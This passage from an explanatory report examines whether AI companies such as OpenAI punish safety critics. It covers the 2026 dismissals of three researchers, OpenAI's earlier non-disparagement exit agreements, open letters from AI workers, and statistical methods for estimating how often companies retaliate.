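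California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already issued a subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from OpenAI's models. The FTC was also already investigating AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is known to cover the dismissals, though either could obtain records of how OpenAI handled METR's investigation.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI a letter about the dismissals. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter requested answers by 13 November, but no public reply was known by early December.

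The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but they were still asking OpenAI for the facts needed to support that description. Their account of the phone checks and Signal messages does not appear to come from their own investigation, so it adds little to the press reports. OpenAI's answers would be more useful, especially on how it had treated other people.

### Records that would decide the matter

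Much of the dispute concerns facts that OpenAI can check.

| Question | Records to examine | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the investigation begin? | The request that opened it and the list of people examined | It began after the Astra article and covered everyone with access to the leaked details | It began after the September posts and covered only critics |
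| Did Korbak exceed his role? | METR's agreement, Korbak's instructions and his messages | He disclosed forbidden information after a warning | He answered questions his managers wanted him to answer |
| Did Balesni share secrets? | Original and edited documents, and managers' replies | The edited versions revealed protected designs without approval | Managers approved them, or they revealed nothing secret |
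| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | IT requests, email logs and her message to the executive | She repeatedly opened sensitive emails | She opened one and reported it within minutes |
| Was dismissal the normal penalty? | Files on similar breaches by staff who were not critics | They also lost their jobs | They received warnings or no penalty |

Wang's account is the easiest to test. Email systems often record who opened a message and when, and IT requests normally leave a dated record. Those records could confirm her account within a day without revealing the email's contents, but they would not show whether OpenAI had a second charge against her.

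The Signal messages may be gone, since the setting deletes them from both people's phones. Greenblatt could say what the researchers told him, but he might be protecting them or himself. METR could confirm what it learned from Korbak, but it declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. METR also depends on OpenAI for access, so it has a reason to avoid taking sides.

The most valuable records for judging motive would be messages among the people who decided on the dismissals. A proposal to dismiss Korbak that listed his posts on X alongside the METR charge would be strong evidence that criticism contributed. A proposal that discussed only the breaches and compared the penalty with earlier cases would strongly support OpenAI.

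The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Any of the three that has access to the personnel files could commission a review without publishing secret information. No such review was publicly known by early December. Like an investigation of Beiermeister's dismissal, a review would need to examine OpenAI's decision to dismiss them as well as the researchers' conduct.

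## Missing cases, publicised cases and how often critics are punished

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni comes from the three researchers. Critics who lose a job, an account or a contract and say nothing leave little public trace. Critics to whom nothing happens also leave little trace, because there is no incident to report. Nobody can say how often AI companies punish critics without some idea of how many people are in each group.

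### Why some cases become public

Punished critics often have good reasons to keep quiet. A company may pay them a settlement on condition that they don't discuss the dispute. A researcher who has lost API access may hope to get it back, and a contractor may want more work from the same company. AI is a small industry, so an employee who accuses one developer may worry about how other developers will react. Some critics may not suspect retaliation, for instance because they believed a manager who blamed the budget.

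Other selection effects make retaliation look more common than it is. A critic who loses access through a technical fault may sincerely believe it was punishment, especially if the company gives no reason. Reporters have more reason to write about a company that cut off a critic than about one that closed a few hundred accounts by mistake. Confidentiality may then prevent the company from giving an innocent explanation.

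A headline can also make an ordinary loss look like a penalty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the "whistleblower gave up his equity" to leave. But Anthropic employees' equity vested, or became theirs to keep, after six months, and Coxon left after four, so Anthropic had not taken anything from him. Someone compiling a list of punished critics from headlines might wrongly include him.

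### An example with 1,000 critics

In an invented example, 1,000 people criticise an AI company in a year. Fifty of them lose access or work for ordinary reasons, and the company takes access or work away from another 10 as punishment. Retaliation therefore explains 10 of the 60 losses, or about 17 per cent, but the public hears only about the people who speak out about their loss.

| | Ordinary losses | Punishments | Share that are punishments |
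|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Known cases if 10% of ordinary losses and 40% of punishments become public | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Known cases if 10% of both become public | 5 | 1 | 17% |

If punished critics are four times as likely to speak out, retaliation looks far more common among known cases than it really is. If both groups are equally likely to speak out, the share is right, but nine of the 10 punishments stay hidden. In odds form:

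odds among known cases = true odds × (share of punishments made public ÷ share of ordinary losses made public)

The true odds are 10 to 50, or 1 to 5. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 5, which is a share of 44 per cent. If reporters were also twice as likely to cover a genuine punishment, the odds would be 8 to 5, or 62 per cent. But reporters often can't tell which cases are genuine. If they covered both kinds equally, the share would stay at 44 per cent.

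A count of punishments can be nearly right even when many of the cases in it are wrong. If all nine people in the 44 per cent scenario accused the company of punishing them, and everyone believed them, the public would count nine punishments. That is close to the true number of 10, but five of the nine accusations would be mistaken.

Publicity also matters when judging a single case. Suppose a changed explanation has a likelihood ratio of 3. For a loss chosen at random from the company's records, the starting odds of retaliation are 1 to 5, and the changed explanation raises the probability to 38 per cent. For a case found in the news, the starting odds are 4 to 5, and the probability rises to 71 per cent. Nobody knows how much publicity should change the odds for real AI companies, or even in which direction.

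The invented company punishes 1 per cent of its critics. Readers cannot calculate this rate from the shares in the table alone, because they also need the total number of critics, which is 1,000.

### Few punishments can mean tolerance or fear

Even a complete list of critics would leave out people who were too frightened to speak. Imagine two companies, each with 1,000 people who would like to criticise it. At the tolerant company, 900 speak and managers punish nine of them. At the feared company, only 20 speak and managers punish 10. The totals are almost the same, but the tolerant company punishes 1 per cent of the critics who speak and the feared company punishes half. If the feared company frightened those 20 people into silence too, the number of critics it punished would fall to zero.

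A secret punishment can remove a troublesome critic, but it won't deter others who never hear of it. People can still learn what might happen to them without press coverage, either from colleagues who talk about a dismissal or from threats in their own contracts.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in *A Right to Warn*, an open letter reproduced by Mowshowitz, that some of them feared retaliation. They asked companies to create anonymous channels for raising concerns and not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

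Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the request about confidential information, writing that AI company leaders had long supported staff who worried publicly about the dangers of AI, and that the only red line was sharing secrets. On this account, punishments are rare because few people share secrets. But the letter's signers may also have had reason to be afraid. An employee might feel free to discuss human extinction in general terms and still be afraid to criticise the safety testing of next month's product.

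One way to tell whether a company tolerates criticism or its critics are afraid to speak is to check whether criticism increases after a threat is lifted. OpenAI's exit agreements allow a partial test of this.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements hid criticism

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage Willison quoted. People who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth a great deal.

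The secrecy term made the missing cases especially hard to count. A former employee who said that an agreement prevented them from commenting would have broken it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who was afraid of losing money. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after Piper's report, estimated that the company had prevented hundreds of people from criticising it.

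OpenAI also pressured people to sign quickly. It gave at least one departing employee seven days, although the original contract allowed 60. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024, later wrote that OpenAI's paperwork and messages had made it clear he would lose his vested equity after 60 days.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He apologised and said it should never have been in any OpenAI document. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested that he did know. His signature makes his account harder to believe, but it does not prove that he noticed the provision, because executives sometimes sign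 long documents without reading every clause.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from their non-disparagement promises and removing the language from its exit paperwork. The exception was mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress it had caused.

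OpenAI's denial and Kokotajlo's account of giving up his equity are compatible if he refused to sign believing he would lose it, and OpenAI reversed its policy before carrying out the threat. Futurism thought the denial seemed to contradict his account. OpenAI is not publicly known to have cancelled anyone's vested equity, so a count of cancellations would be zero, even though the threat may have kept hundreds of people quiet.

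Companies often ask departing staff not to disparage them, usually in return for severance pay. But OpenAI was threatening to take away something employees had already earned, and was hiding the arrangement from those who had not yet left. Whatever its purpose, the agreement made former employees' public silence nearly worthless as evidence that they had no complaints.

### What happened after OpenAI lifted the threat

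The open letter appeared 12 days after OpenAI's message. Seven of its 13 signers were former OpenAI employees, five of whom gave their names. This is some evidence that the agreements had been suppressing criticism, but publicity about the agreements may also have prompted people to speak.

The letter did not reveal a large number of hidden punishments. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations of any kind, and noted that the signers' remaining agreements might explain this. Leopold Aschenbrenner described his dismissal publicly around the same time, but he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents, so the release had not brought his case to light. If the agreements had been hiding dozens of retaliatory dismissals, one might have expected at least a few to emerge that summer.

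People could have had other reasons to stay silent, however. They still had a duty to protect confidential information, and many still owned equity in OpenAI. They could normally sell it only in tender offers, sales that the company organises and controls. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its rules to let current and former employees take part equally, but someone waiting to sell might still have preferred not to criticise the company.

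The exception for mutual agreements leaves an unknown number of people bound, and individual settlements can still require silence. People who haven't said publicly that OpenAI released them aren't necessarily still bound, though, because they may see no reason to announce it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 criticised it publicly within days. Under the old terms, they might have had to choose between doing so and keeping their vested equity.

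### Looking for critics who kept their jobs

Estimating how often companies punish critics requires a group of critics chosen before anyone knows what happened to them. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are an obvious candidate. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on its first day contains 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni are on it.

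The researchers later counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed. OpenAI is known to have dismissed three of them, about 0.8 per cent, within roughly two months. That share is small, but OpenAI has not published the dismissal rate for similar staff who didn't sign. The three dismissals apparently came from the same investigation, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. OpenAI may also have dismissed other signers without the press reporting it.

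A bigger problem is that signing the letter was hardly criticism, and a company has little reason to punish people for supporting something it supports too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work.

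Seventy signers added comments, and a few were more critical of their employers. One Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Following people who made remarks like this would reveal more than following everyone who signed. Another 267 signers were anonymous. If their employers don't know who they are, they can't be punished for signing and shouldn't count towards the total.

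The nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees who signed an early 2026 letter about military AI are a better group to follow. They urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers were therefore opposing a deal their own employers might want. No published study is known to compare their later careers with those of colleagues who didn't sign.

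Three of the 2024 letter's seven named signers appear on the July 2026 list as employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda was still at Google, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, were at Anthropic. Signing evidently did not stop them from working in the industry. But Nanda had said he had no specific criticism of his employers, and Anthropic had little reason to mind criticism of a rival.

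### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon's criticism was much more pointed than the July letter, which he had also signed. He accused companies of racing to build AI that could improve itself, though he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify before the City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies. By early December there were no reports that Anthropic had sued him or taken any other action against him.

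This is only weak evidence of tolerance, because Coxon had resigned before he spoke, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss him, and he had no vested Anthropic equity to lose. Anthropic's treatment of colleagues who agreed with him is more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. By early December, there were no reports that Hubinger had lost his job.

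Amodei's reaction makes even this evidence less useful. He said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). If the chief executive largely accepts a criticism, staff can probably repeat it safely. Anthropic might react differently to an employee who said it had misled investors or hidden a failed safety test.

A fair sample would also include outside critics who kept their access, such as METR, and independent researchers with ordinary accounts, whose continued access nobody reports.

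### What figures from other workplaces can show

The EEOC's statistics cover far more cases than the AI industry can provide. In the 2020 fiscal year, the agency received 67,448 charges of job discrimination, and 37,632 of them (about 56 per cent) included an allegation of retaliation. In a typical year, it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law in only a few per cent of retaliation charges, and no reasonable cause in roughly two-thirds. Most of the rest end in settlement, withdrawal or closure for procedural reasons.

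None of these figures measures how likely an employer is to punish someone who complains. The 56 per cent covers people who filed charges, not everyone who complained about discrimination. The low rate of findings in employees' favour doesn't mean nearly all the other employees were wrong, because the agency may have lacked evidence and employees can still sue. Settlements can hide strong cases, but employers also settle weak ones to save legal costs. The statistics also exclude outside critics and employees who warn about dangerous AI without complaining of discrimination.

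*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) gives a much higher figure. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had brought about 17 per cent of the cases to light. Of the employees who were named, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

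An AI company would not necessarily punish 82 per cent of its critics. The figure comes from a few dozen people at most, and relies on what they said had happened to them. They had exposed alleged frauds serious enough to become public, which can threaten a company's survival. The sample would leave out an employee whose manager listened and quietly fixed the problem, and one whom the company dismissed before anyone else discovered the fraud.

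*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. It compares other companies with those that had to find new auditors after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. New auditors, investors and regulators looked at Andersen's former clients unusually closely, so frauds that had already begun there were more likely to come out.

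Researchers could try something similar when an AI company releases people from secrecy agreements. Suppose a company releases 300 former employees, and the number with credible public accounts of retaliation rises from two to six. At most a third of the cases were visible before the release, and the share would be lower if some people were still too frightened to speak. The method depends on people being free to talk and on someone checking their accounts. OpenAI's 2024 release only partly freed people to talk, and nobody surveyed them.

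### Better ways to count

A register of every access termination would remove the need to rely on critics and reporters. Companies would record when they decided to end access, what rule they cited, whether they gave a warning, whether the decision-maker knew of any criticism, and what happened on appeal. The register should also include lapsed contracts and hidden reductions in service. An independent body could hold the full records, because they might reveal private data or help attackers avoid detection.

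The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms to submit their reasons for removing content or suspending accounts to a public database. A similar database for AI developers would show how often they cite each rule, but companies might choose vague categories. Researchers would also have to decide who counts as a critic. They should do this using material published before each decision, without knowing who lost access. Otherwise, they might search harder for criticism by people they know were cut off.

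With such a register, researchers could compare critics with similar non-critics. They would need to match the two groups on account age, earlier warnings, and the volume and type of requests, including any red teaming.

Even a well-matched study could miss rare retaliation. In the invented example, 6 per cent of critics lose access or work, including both ordinary losses and punishments. If 5 per cent of matched non-critics also do, a study would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is more than eight times the number of critics in the example. If the company punished enough critics to raise the 6 per cent to 15 per cent, about 140 people in each group would be enough. Matching is therefore a realistic way to detect widespread retaliation, but not to show that a company never retaliates.

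Confidential surveys could reach people who never spoke and so don't appear in a register. A survey should go to everyone in a defined group, such as all former employees from a given year, because an open invitation would attract people with strong grievances. It should ask whether they had wanted to criticise the company, whether they did, what happened next, and what reason the company gave. The answers would help distinguish a company that tolerates criticism from one that people are afraid to criticise.

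Randomised response is a survey technique that can protect people who are afraid to answer. Each respondent privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say honestly whether the company punished them for criticism. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one person. If 55 per cent of the group answer "yes", about 50 per cent did so because they got heads. The other 5 per cent came from the half who answered honestly, which suggests that the company punished about 10 per cent of the group.

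The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points, so the survey could not measure a punishment rate of 1 per cent. It would also record people's beliefs about what happened, and they can be wrong about motive. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found that the share of employees who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 44 per cent in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2020. Employers' behaviour probably didn't change that much in three years, so some of the rise may reflect how the surveys chose people or asked the question. Checking a sample of the answers against company records would help show how many described retaliation rather than losses from ordinary business decisions.
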